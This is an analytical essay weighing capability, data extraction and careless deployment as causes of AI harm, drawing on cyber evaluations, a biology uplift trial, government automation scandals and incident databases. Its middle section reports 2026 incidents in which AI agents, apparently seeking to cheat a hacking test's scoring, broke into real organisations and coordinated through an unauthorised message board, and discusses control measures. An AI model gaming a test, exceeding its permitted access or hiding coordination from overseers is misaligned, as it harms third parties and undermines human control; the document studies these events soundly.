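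In cybersecurity, evaluators can test a model by letting it attack a realistic target. AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the steps are grouped into nine milestones, so evaluators can see how far the model got even when an attempt fails. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens.

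In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the network The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version finished in 6 of 10 attempts and also solved a second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

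These results are impressive, but the target was easy. The evaluators told the models to attack and gave them network access at the start. Nobody was defending the network, and the models were not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm in a real company. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once it had access, but declined to say whether it could attack well-defended ones. The UK government has also cautioned that tests in synthetic environments give a limited understanding of real use. In September 2026 the security company Irregular tested a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, on a range of targets. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a meaningful risk to real systems because the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws, although the model had no success against fully hardened targets.

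The speed of improvement is a stronger argument for the capability view than any single score. AISI also uses shorter tasks to estimate the length of task, in expert working time, that the best models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. The exact rate is uncertain because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for them. It also caps each task at 2.5 million tokens, so its results understate what the newest models can do.

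Open-weight models are also fairly close behind the leading models. In 2025 they were six to ten months behind on cyber tasks, and a later AISI comparison found a smaller gap, though it did not cover the most recent advances. If the gap stays that small, restricting access to the best model would delay misuse of similar capabilities by months.

Sceptics reply that the predicted disaster hasn't happened. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, they argue that GPT-5.5 is about as good as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. This is a good argument against expecting immediate chaos, but a weaker one against the slower risk, since criminals take time to adopt tools and many victims never learn how an attacker got in.

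Records of actual attacks give the sceptics some support. For 2024 and 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found large rises in data theft and ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, but judged that AI was probably secondary to other causes and had mostly made existing methods faster or larger in scale. The same AI skills also help defenders. In a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted in real software, and a company can use such a system to repair its own programs before criminals attack them.

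### A trial with 153 novices

The evidence on biological weapons is weaker. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts on a written test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested whether such knowledge helps beginners do laboratory work.

The participants were 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, where they had to work out for themselves which materials and procedures to use. One group had internet access, and the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, with the safety filters that screen dangerous questions switched off.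 The people who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Together the tasks modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that gene therapists use to carry genes into cells. Of the 77 people with AI models, 4 completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

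The models may still have helped a little. Among people with AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. Completion rates were also higher with AI at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, the researchers combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that access to AI multiplied success at a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI reduced success, to 2.62.

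So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference therefore rules out a huge effect but not a moderate one.

The failures show why a high test score didn't turn into skilled work. Models often recommended the wrong DNA fragments and reagents, and beginners were unlikely to notice. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to handle a sample without contaminating it. Over the weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

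Taking the models away would have removed little or none of this group's success at the core sequence, which substantially weakens the claim that AI already lets novices make biological weapons. An advocate of the capability view can reply that expected harm also depends on severity, so even a 1.4-fold increase in a tiny probability might matter if the result were a pandemic. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. But it left out obtaining the materials and setting up a laboratory, both of which a real attacker would have to do. Hong and colleagues, whose funders include the industry's Frontier Model Forum, warn against treating their figures as a worst case.

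### AI agents that entered real systems

Until the summer of 2026, most evidence that an AI system might cause harm by itself came from tests. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, published *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which describes an intrusion into its systems that an autonomous AI agent system carried out from beginning to end. The company did not yet know whose agent system it was.

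Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills. Hugging Face later dated the activity to between 9 and 13 July and counted more than 17,600 hacking actions, according to Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026). Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

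Outside researchers have also examined the agents' behaviour. Two staff members from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do unaided, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days investigating at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents that used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a hack lasting several days. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. The investigation was short, but most incidents get far less outside scrutiny.

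Personal data seems to have played almost no part in causing the intrusion. OpenAI said the models were looking for information to help them cheat on the hacking test, and METR's investigators thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring worked. The models did reach a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and when Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, it was still checking whether they had reached customers' data. Personal data could therefore have made the consequences worse.

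The surveillance business model explains very little here either, since no advertiser or data buyer stood to gain. Competition may have encouraged OpenAI to test such models quickly, but that is an incentive to build capability fast rather than to collect data.

Capability clearly mattered. Two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes the intrusion primarily to the research model, which it describes as highly capable. A weaker model would probably have failed. But the intrusion also required a test environment that failed to contain the agents, so better containment would have prevented it just as surely as a weaker model. As in the scam, an analyst could truthfully attribute nearly all of the harm to either cause.

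*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts such causes into three groups without treating them as competing explanations: system factors, such as training data and the behaviour that training rewarded; contextual factors, such as the task and the tools available to the agent; and cognitive errors, such as misunderstanding a request. At Hugging Face, the test and its containment were contextual factors, and the models' skill came from system factors. To go further, investigators would need the agents' logs and access to the system, and public incident databases rarely provide either.

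Anthropic's incidents look more like mistakes in the set-up. On 30 July the company disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some as early as April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) names Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and reports that malicious software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Anthropic established these facts itself, so there is less independent evidence than for Hugging Face. Calling the evaluations misconfigured puts much of the blame on the people who arranged them, so the case is weaker evidence of misalignment. It is still evidence of capability, because a model that couldn't hack would have done no damage after the same mistake.

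A developer's agent also entered the Australian Medicare portal in 2026. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, so personal data affects the stakes more here than in the other cases. An intruder, human or AI, can take less from a health agency that holds fewer records. But the agent's ability to get in did not come from the records, and a health insurer needs to keep some.

### Whittaker's objection

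Whittaker, whose criticism of agents concerns privacy, rejects warnings about loss of control as having no scientific basis. There are good reasons for this objection. The argument that capability will lead to catastrophe depends on a chain of predictions, and nobody has a defensible way to calculate the probability of each one. Some of the laboratory evidence depends on artificial instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says there is not enough evidence to determine whether the behaviour of today's systems will develop into loss of control. A warning that an AI system might become uncontrollable also advertises how powerful it is.

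The suspicion that reports of dangerous AI capabilities are advertising doesn't fit the Hugging Face case. The victim discovered the intrusion and reported it to the police before it knew that OpenAI was involved. OpenAI then had to admit that its models had attacked another company, which is unlikely to help sell them.

The incident also changes the scientific evidence. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* stated that nobody had reported an AI system carrying out a complete cyberattack in the real world. Five months later, Hugging Face reported one. The agents kept going for days, cooperated through a channel their developer had not approved, and broke into another company's systems to deal with a test. Researchers had predicted this general pattern, in which an agent pursues a score by means nobody intended. One of the investigators, writing on Planned Obsolescence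 in a personal capacity, called the incident a major warning shot.

The intrusion was still a long way from loss of control. Hugging Face had begun to contain it by the time OpenAI's team made contact, and the activity ended within days. The agents' behaviour was directed at a test, and nothing in the companies' accounts suggests that they were accumulating resources for a larger purpose. The 2026 incidents support the claim that capable agents can do real harm that nobody asked for, but they do not establish that people would be unable to stop such agents. Whittaker's criticism of that part of the argument still has force.

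Whittaker's complaint is stronger if it is about which harms get attention. Harding and Kirk-Giannini find that people in AI safety often treat privacy, bias and the unpaid use of artists' work as marginal to their field, and define it by catastrophes that future systems might cause. They argue that researchers should judge every effort to reduce harm from AI on its merits. That would mean taking Whittaker's privacy concerns more seriously without dismissing warnings about loss of control.

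According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to find out whether particular reinforcement learning runs encouraged the agents' behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. A full investigation could take weeks or months. If the training runs were responsible, a developer might be able to change what training rewards while keeping most of the model's skill.

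## The view that harm comes from unreliable systems and careless deployment

Some researchers think most AI harm comes from systems that work badly, or that organisations use in unsuitable settings without adequate checks. They want to know who uses a system, on whom, and what happens when it makes a mistake. They disagree with both the people who blame data extraction and the people who blame capability, two groups that tend to assume AI systems work. Critics of the surveillance business model worry that companies predict behaviour too well, and safety researchers worry that models will become too good at hacking or biology.

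### Systems that do not work as claimed

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, argue that critics of AI believe companies' claims about their products almost as often as customers do. One of their examples is Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy notorious for profiling voters with Facebook data. Its product was barely better than chance at guessing people's personalities. This fits Doctorow's complaint that Zuboff accepts the industry's marketing claims.

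To show how systems fail, Raji and colleagues started with a crowdsourced register of more than 800 controversies over AI and automation. They kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which technology sold as AI or as "data-driven" had failed, and sorted them by cause:

- **Impossible tasks.** No program can detect criminality from a face. Predictive policing needs accurate data on where crimes occur, and police only have records of the crimes that people report or officers look for.
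- **Engineering failures.** Idaho built a formula in 2011 to limit Medicaid help for people with developmental disabilities. Errors in the state's records were so common that the team had to throw out two-thirds of them first.
- **Failures after deployment.** Police in Las Vegas used unsuitable photographs in almost half of one year's facial recognition searches, which made false matches much more likely.
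- **Communication failures.** Amazon said police should set its face-matching software to at least 95% confidence, but it had promoted settings of 80% or 85%.

Michigan's MIDAS program falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment benefit fraud. One of them, Brian Russell, filed for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. In Idaho, people could appeal, but the officials who heard the appeals thought they lacked the authority or expertise to question the formula's result. Raji and colleagues treat a working appeals process as a safety feature.

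Because they selected cases of failure, their collection shows how AI systems fail but not how often. It also predates ChatGPT. In 2022 they called fears about loss of control extremely premature, reasoning that a system has to work at all before it can work too well. That argument was fair then but is much weaker now that agents have broken into real companies. Capability is still uneven, though, and leading models gave the novices in the Boston trial some bad laboratory advice. Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper by Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and others that proposes that developers measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind.

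### Safety depends on the setting

Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Kapoor make a broader argument in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). The text of a phishing email can be ordinary, perhaps mentioning a deadline and asking the recipient to click on a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to. A developer could therefore reliably stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails. The same problem applies to the phone-company scam, because a real phone company with a real billing error might send its customers almost the same apology.

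Narayanan and Kapoor find this pattern in other kinds of misuse. Most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist asks are ordinary questions about synthetic biology. In a disinformation campaign, true but misleading posts can do more than false ones. They cite research which found that such posts did about 50 times as much as false ones to increase vaccine hesitancy on social media. A model that never wrote a false sentence could therefore still help the campaign. They want most defences placed where attacks arrive, such as in email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses.

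Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions to their claim that AI safety is not a model property. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so developers should train models to refuse to make them. They also say that their argument applies less strongly to accidents and to systems that game their rewards. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objects that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the place of use. This seems right, and the exceptions mean the two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that a company hosting a model can review hundreds of requests from one account, which gives it some of the context the model lacks and makes a criminal easier to spot than from a single request. Nobody can do this when criminals run an open-weight model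 on their own computers.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming something like a separate species. Narayanan told the magazine Persuasion in 2026 that many bottlenecks lie between a rise in capability and its effects on the world, and that he expects those effects to take decades. Companies have to build products, and organisations have to change how they work. If he is right, people have a long time to decide where AI belongs. But attackers can use a new tool without waiting for organisations to change, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in May 2026. The slow-adoption argument is therefore more convincing about jobs than about cybercrime.

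### System safety

Engineers have been making a similar argument about software for decades. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, distinguish "downstream" from "upstream" safety. Traditional engineers assess downstream safety, such as whether a self-driving car is safe on particular roads, at certain speeds and in certain weather. Researchers on frontier models usually study upstream safety, such as whether a model can evade human control or explain how to make a bomb, whatever the setting.

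In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Roel Dobbe (2025) argues that the upstream question cannot be answered on its own. Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, was replying to the first *International AI Safety Report*, published a week earlier. He draws on system safety, a discipline that identifies and controls hazards across equipment, software, operators and management. Nancy Leveson, who pioneered the discipline, warned engineers against confusing safety with reliability.

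Dobbe points out that facial recognition can be highly reliable and still endanger people, because a government can use it to find members of a minority it wants to persecute. In Dobbe's other example, aviation weather forecasts are often wrong, but flying remains safe because crews get updated measurements and train for sudden changes. An engineer therefore has to start from what would be dangerous in a particular setting and work back to what the model must do. The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know the setting, which is why Dobbe calls "Safe General-Purpose AI" an oxymoron.

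He also objects to the report's description of malfunctions as harms that users did not intend. A developer who knows that a chatbot invents facts can foresee the resulting harm much better than a member of the public can. Calling the harm unintended could shift responsibility to the person least able to prevent it.

Dobbe's argument is a good reason to distrust any certificate that a chatbot is safe in general. He also suggests that where errors are dangerous, organisations should often choose simpler models that engineers can understand. This advice is less convincing, because the best-documented disaster of automated government in the past decade used a calculation that a schoolchild could follow.

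### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's government used an automated scheme called Robodebt to recover welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. People on benefits reported their income every fortnight, whereas the tax office had an annual figure. The scheme compared the two by spreading the annual figure evenly over the year, a method called income averaging.

Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 between July and December, then lost her job and claimed benefits until June, correctly reporting no income. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, which makes it look as though she earned A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she was claiming benefits and hid A$13,000 in total. According to The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’*, the system issued a debt notice in such cases without human oversight.

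A Senate inquiry estimated in *Accountability and justice* (2022) that the government had raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of them, often through private debt collectors, to repay almost A$752 million. Some people suffered severe psychological harm, and Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reports that the scheme was linked to suicides.

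Robodebt used data from tax returns and benefit claims that the government already held, and the program did its arithmetic correctly. The harm began when officials treated the result as proof of a debt and left people to disprove it. According to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*, the scheme was part of a package meant to save A$1.5 billion over five years, and it cost government agencies alone A$971 million.

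The government also had plenty of warning. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, took evidence from 115 witnesses, and The New Daily (2023) reports that it heard of officials ignoring serious questions about whether the scheme was legal. Heavy public criticism had begun by the end of 2016, but the government did not stop relying on averaging alone until November 2019, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful that year. The commission's final report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", according to JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023).

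Raymond Sun, a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, noted that Robodebt was technically not an AI system. Someone could reasonably refuse to count it as an AI harm for that reason. But it is a useful comparison because it shows how much damage an institution can do with records, arithmetic and pressure to save money. An analyst who finds similar damage around a more advanced system shouldn't assume that the advanced technology caused it.

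### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch case did involve a more advanced system. The Netherlands pays parents in advance towards the cost of childcare, and for years the tax authority treated small errors in their paperwork harshly. A parent who had received €10,000 and couldn't account for €500 might have to repay all €10,000. If officials decided that a parent had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, they could also refuse a manageable repayment plan. Many families lost their savings or their homes.

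From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring model to choose applications for closer inspection. The Dutch data protection authority later found that the model had used whether an applicant was Dutch as an indicator of risk. It also found that the tax authority had kept records of second nationalities that it should have deleted in 2014. About 1.4 million people were still on file as dual nationals in May 2018. The regulator judged these practices unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021.

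But officials could ruin families without the model. In 2017 the National Ombudsman published an inquiry into 232 families whose payments the authority had stopped because it suspected the agency that arranged their childcare. Officials cut off the agency's customers as a group before establishing whether each family had done anything wrong. The authority demanded all-or-nothing repayments because it read the law strictly, and the country's highest administrative court upheld that reading until October 2019.

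Politicians demanded a crackdown after news reports in 2013 about Bulgarian gangs claiming Dutch benefits. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and it blamed parliament and the courts as well as ministers and officials. The government resigned the following month.

The risk model probably made the harm more discriminatory by directing attention towards people without Dutch nationality, but the all-or-nothing rule determined the size of the debts. If the authority had kept that rule and selected families at random, it would have ruined different families. If it had kept the model but asked parents to repay only what they couldn't justify, being selected would have been unfair and unpleasant, but seldom ruinous.

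### What the two scandals owe to data and to failure

Both governments matched records that people had little choice but to provide. Australians have to file tax returns, and the government reused the figures to allege debts, so Robodebt arguably counts as data extraction. A strict rule against using tax data for other purposes would have prevented the scheme. The Dutch regulator's objection was directly about data. But the surveillance business model explains neither scandal. The only businesses that clearly profited from Robodebt were the debt collectors, who earned A$11.6 million.

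Robodebt's notices were also a technical failure, because they claimed debts that people didn't owe. But no model, however capable, could have fixed the calculation, because an annual total doesn't show which fortnights someone worked. This makes the calculation an impossible task in Raji and colleagues' sense. Officials could have solved the problem by getting fortnightly figures from employers before demanding money.

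Withholding the tax records, dropping the averaging or adding the missing check would each have prevented nearly all the harm, so the shares add up to far more than 100%, as in the scam table. Careless deployment therefore wasn't the only cause, but the third view is stronger on remedies. A ban on matching records would also stop governments from finding real overpayments, while a proper check would remove the false debts and leave the real ones.

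Effective checks are hard to provide. Sun summarised the commission's message as a call for a human in the loop, but in Idaho humans reviewed appeals and deferred to the formula. A reviewer needs the time and authority to overrule the system. Governments automate to save money, and paying enough such reviewers would use up some of the savings, so institutions under financial pressure have a reason to skimp on them.

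### Agents that act beyond their instructions

Robodebt did only what officials set it up to do, and a minister could have ended it at any time. An organisation has less control over an agent that chooses its own steps. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during a test are therefore a hard case for people who blame careless deployment. Nobody had deployed the research model that did most of the hacking, and Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests.

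In September 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They distinguish alignment, which changes a model to make harmful actions less likely, from control, which uses measures outside the model. They argue that known control methods would have prevented the intrusion and that OpenAI failed to use them. In their view the company's problem was as much organisational as technical. They want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they think extra money for control would achieve more than extra money for alignment.

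They also admit that their 2025 essay paid too little attention to risks during development and testing because it concentrated on widespread deployment. They say they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how quickly models could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity. In 2024 they rated the added risk from open models that find software flaws as low. Now they think agents may soon make widespread cyberattacks possible.

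The reply saves the position by treating a test as a kind of deployment, which is reasonable when the test has a route to the internet. But it also makes capability part of the explanation again. Officials can list everything a debt program will do, but a developer can't list everything a skilled agent might try, so the controls have to stop actions that nobody foresaw and grow stronger as the agent does. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that control is not a solved problem and will need heavy investment to keep pace. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts the development of AI, rejects their earlier claim that control without alignment is enough. If an agent escapes from a company that did use the known methods, the AI Futures Project will have a much stronger case than Kapoor and Narayanan.

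Kapoor and Narayanan take some comfort from how the 2026 incidents came to light. The behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces, so companies and governments have time to respond. This is encouraging only about the agents that people have caught, because the evidence would not include an agent that hid its traces well.

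## What incident records and expert surveys show

Incident records are the broadest evidence of what has already gone wrong, but they include only harms that somebody noticed and reported, which limits how far they can settle the dispute. They also can't cover possible future harms, so other researchers have asked experts how likely and how bad those might be.

### How an incident database works

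The AI Incident Database is a non-profit project that has collected news reports of harms and near misses involving AI since November 2020. Mia Hoffmann's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (2025), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, put its size at more than 1,200 incidents, 279 of them added in 2025. One entry may describe a single wrongful arrest, and another a trend with thousands of victims. Some describe no harm, such as an experiment in which security researchers showed they could make a Tesla on autopilot veer into oncoming traffic.

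The OECD's monitor also gathers news reports, but its editors choose and process them differently. Neither project's totals measure how dangerous AI is. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that a raw count combines how readily people report a harm, how widely people use the systems, and how often each use does harm. If reports about chatbots double in a year, chatbots may have become more dangerous, twice as many people may be using them, or newspapers may have become more interested. Sean McGregor, a co-author of the paper, works for the Responsible AI Collaborative, which publishes the AI Incident Database.

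Their worked example shows how much the number of entries can differ from the number of harms. They searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. For 2024 they found two entries, each about one person. For 2025 they found 12 entries, which they estimated to cover between 10,014 and 110,025 cases because some entries describe many people. One covers a figure that OpenAI published about its users. The number of entries rose sixfold, while the estimated number of cases rose at least 5,000-fold.

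### Six mechanisms of harm

CSET's coders read incident reports and judge what caused each incident by reconstructing the "chain of harm", the series of events between the deployment of an AI system and the harm. They count an incident as AI harm only if the system's behaviour links directly to the harm. Hoffmann studied more than 200 incidents in this way and found six recurring mechanisms. Those incidents weren't a random selection, so she then tested the categories on a random sample of 200 from the AI Incident Database.

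| Mechanism | What happens | One of Hoffmann's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer builds the system to do harm | Apps that make fake nude images of real people |
| Misuse | A user does harm against the developer's intentions | Forum users cloned celebrities' voices to make hateful recordings |
| Attacks on AI systems | Someone hacks or tricks the system | Users got ChatGPT to ignore its safeguards and give instructions for crimes |
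| AI failure | The system makes errors, breaks down or gives biased results | An Arkansas program miscalculated home-care hours for more than 19% of the people in a scheme |
| Failure of human oversight | The people checking the system miss its mistakes or defer to it | Reviewers in Britain accepted a faulty cheating detector's results |
| Integration harm | A working system does harm because of the setting | Starbucks scheduling software gave staff unpredictable hours |

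Some incidents fit more than one row. The cheating detector compared recordings of English tests to find people who had taken the test for others, and over three years it flagged 97% of the tests as suspicious. The testing company rejected a result only if two staff members agreed, but it still rejected more than half of the flagged tests, and the government cancelled thousands of visas. Both the software and the reviewers failed badly. Hoffmann uses the case to illustrate failed oversight, but she lets coders assign several mechanisms to one incident, so her totals add up to more than 200.

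AI failures were by far the most common mechanism, accounting for 89 of the 200 incidents. In another 48, Hoffmann couldn't tell whether the harm came from design or from misuse, because outsiders seldom know which model a criminal used. A fake nude image looks the same whether it came from an app built for the purpose or from a general image generator whose rules someone bypassed. The remedies differ because a government can ban the app, but the general image generator has legitimate uses and needs better safeguards.

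Hoffmann concludes that most incidents come from unintentional mechanisms, but this partly reflects a coding rule. When an incident fell on the border between harm by design and integration harm, she assumed it was unintentional unless she had evidence otherwise. The rule is reasonable because she had no access to the companies' internal decisions, but it probably makes some deliberate harm look accidental. Critics of the surveillance business model would object most to this rule, since that model's harms are often foreseeable side effects of something a company does on purpose.

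### Does harm correlate only weakly with capability?

Hoffmann also claims that, to date, the risk of harm "correlates only weakly with model capabilities." If she is right, this would seriously weaken the case that AI harms come mainly from technical capability.

But her method can't support the claim. Establishing a correlation requires measuring both capability and harm, and she didn't measure the capability of the systems in her sample or calculate a correlation. Her evidence is a set of examples in which simple, single-purpose systems did harm, such as the Arkansas program. These examples show that a weak system can be harmful, but not whether stronger systems are more harmful on average.

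Her sample also contains only systems that somebody reported. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 organisations use a simple scoring program and 100 use a highly capable agent. In one year, 100 of the scoring programs and 20 of the agents cause a reported incident. A database would hold five times as many incidents from the simple programs, although an agent was 20 times as likely to cause one. To find the real relationship between capability and harm, a researcher would need to know how many systems of each kind were used without causing harm.

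However, Hoffmann notes that malicious misuse in the database more often involves general-purpose models than specialised systems, because one general-purpose model can do so many things. Capability therefore seems to matter for at least this mechanism. She also reports that incidents involving fake pornography surged once easy-to-use apps became widely available, although image generators had existed since about 2017. This suggests that access can matter as much as a new capability.

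Her conclusion makes a stronger argument, that computing power is an inadequate way to predict harm. Regulators often use the computing power used to train a model as a stand-in for its capability. A rule that covered only models above some threshold would miss the Arkansas program and the cheating detector. This is a good argument for regulating weak systems as well, and it doesn't require any claim about correlation.

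### Incidents involving children

A larger collection of incidents covers only people under 18. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) classified 1,331 public reports in which AI harmed a child or plausibly could have. They took 1,143 from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC, another public repository, and 47 from the AI Incident Database. Two team members coded each incident and settled their disagreements by discussion.

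| Main cause | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment and organisational failures | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| Model failures | 196 | 15% |
| Privacy and data governance | 59 | 4% |

The largest cause within the deployment group, with 398 incidents, is what the researchers call a violation of contextual norms. In these cases, a company or school used AI in a way that broke ordinary expectations about safety, age or consent. For example, Snap's chatbot My AI, part of an app popular with teenagers, discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Another 146 incidents in the group involved either overreliance on a system or a misleadingly human-like design, as with companion chatbots.

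Taken at face value, the table offers strong support for blaming careless deployment and very little for blaming data extraction, but there are several reasons to be cautious.

The coders often disagreed. The researchers compared their independent answers on 150 incidents using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and got 0.67 for causes. By convention, firm conclusions require a score above 0.80, and a score between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative ones. Jiao and colleagues therefore call their findings about causes provisional.

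The four totals may be more reliable than that score suggests. The coders had most trouble telling norm violations from breaches of regulation, which both belong to the deployment group, and improper use from malicious use, which both belong to misuse. Confusing either pair wouldn't change the totals. But the boundary between deployment and misuse also seems unclear. Sexualised depictions and sexual exploitation of children account for 447 incidents, and the coders assigned 138 of these to norm violations and 100 to malicious use, so similar harms ended up in both of the largest groups.

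The rule that each incident gets only one cause matters even more. Jiao and colleagues record only the most proximate failure in the chain. In 2025, for example, a weapons detector at a high school in the Baltimore area mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. The researchers classified this as a model failure, but they also say that the mistake was ordinary, that nobody checked the alert before the police responded, and that the procedure made the outcome severe. A coder could easily have filed it under deployment instead.

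This rule especially undercounts data extraction, which usually happens near the beginning of a chain. Under it, the phone-company scam would count as misuse, and the stolen customer file would not be counted. Even a case about data may be put in another category. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission took action against Amazon for keeping children's Alexa recordings after parents had asked it to delete them. A critic of data extraction would call this a clear example, but Jiao and colleagues discuss it as a failure to comply with regulation.

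The table doesn't give capability a fair count either, because its 196 model failures are cases in which AI worked badly. In 2023, students in Almendralejo, Spain, used a commercial app to turn ordinary photographs of their classmates into fake nudes, and shared them. The app did what its users wanted, and the researchers filed the case as malicious use. Someone who blames capability would say the harm came from giving teenagers this ability, but none of the table's four groups counts harms that come from making an ability available.

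### Harms that don't reach the records

News reports favour sudden, dramatic events, especially those covered in English. Mengesha and colleagues warn that databases built from these reports underrepresent chronic and diffuse harms. As a result, the databases probably understate harms from data extraction more than harms from any other source.

Many data harms are diffuse. If a shop uses browsing histories to overcharge a million customers by 50 pence each, it takes £500,000, but no customer loses enough to interest a journalist. Hoffmann explicitly leaves out harms that don't occur as separate events. Data harms are also hard to see. A person who gets a worse insurance quote because of an inference from their shopping rarely finds out, whereas someone who is wrongly arrested knows at once and usually has a lawyer. In the database, Hoffmann found at least 11 incidents of wrongful arrest caused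 by faulty facial recognition.

Data extraction also happens before an organisation deploys an AI system. CSET's chain of harm begins at deployment, so it leaves out the collection of training data and the complaints of novelists and data workers.

Incident databases understate capability harms for different reasons. The harms that worry safety researchers most are rare and severe, but a database counts each event once, regardless of its size. The intrusion at Hugging Face could be a single entry, and so could an offensive search result. Victims of cyberattacks often can't tell whether the attacker used AI. Job losses are diffuse, like the harms of surveillance pricing.

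The records also lag behind the technology. Hoffmann's sample dates from 2025, before any developer had disclosed that its agents had broken into real organisations. Jiao and colleagues include some incidents from 2026, but their data for that year are incomplete and cover only children.

Ordinary failures have none of these problems. They usually involve an identifiable victim and an obvious mistake, and AI systems have been failing in this way for many years, so it isn't surprising that they lead Hoffmann's count. Failures may well be the most common cause of harm, but a database built from news reports would probably make them look that way even if they weren't.

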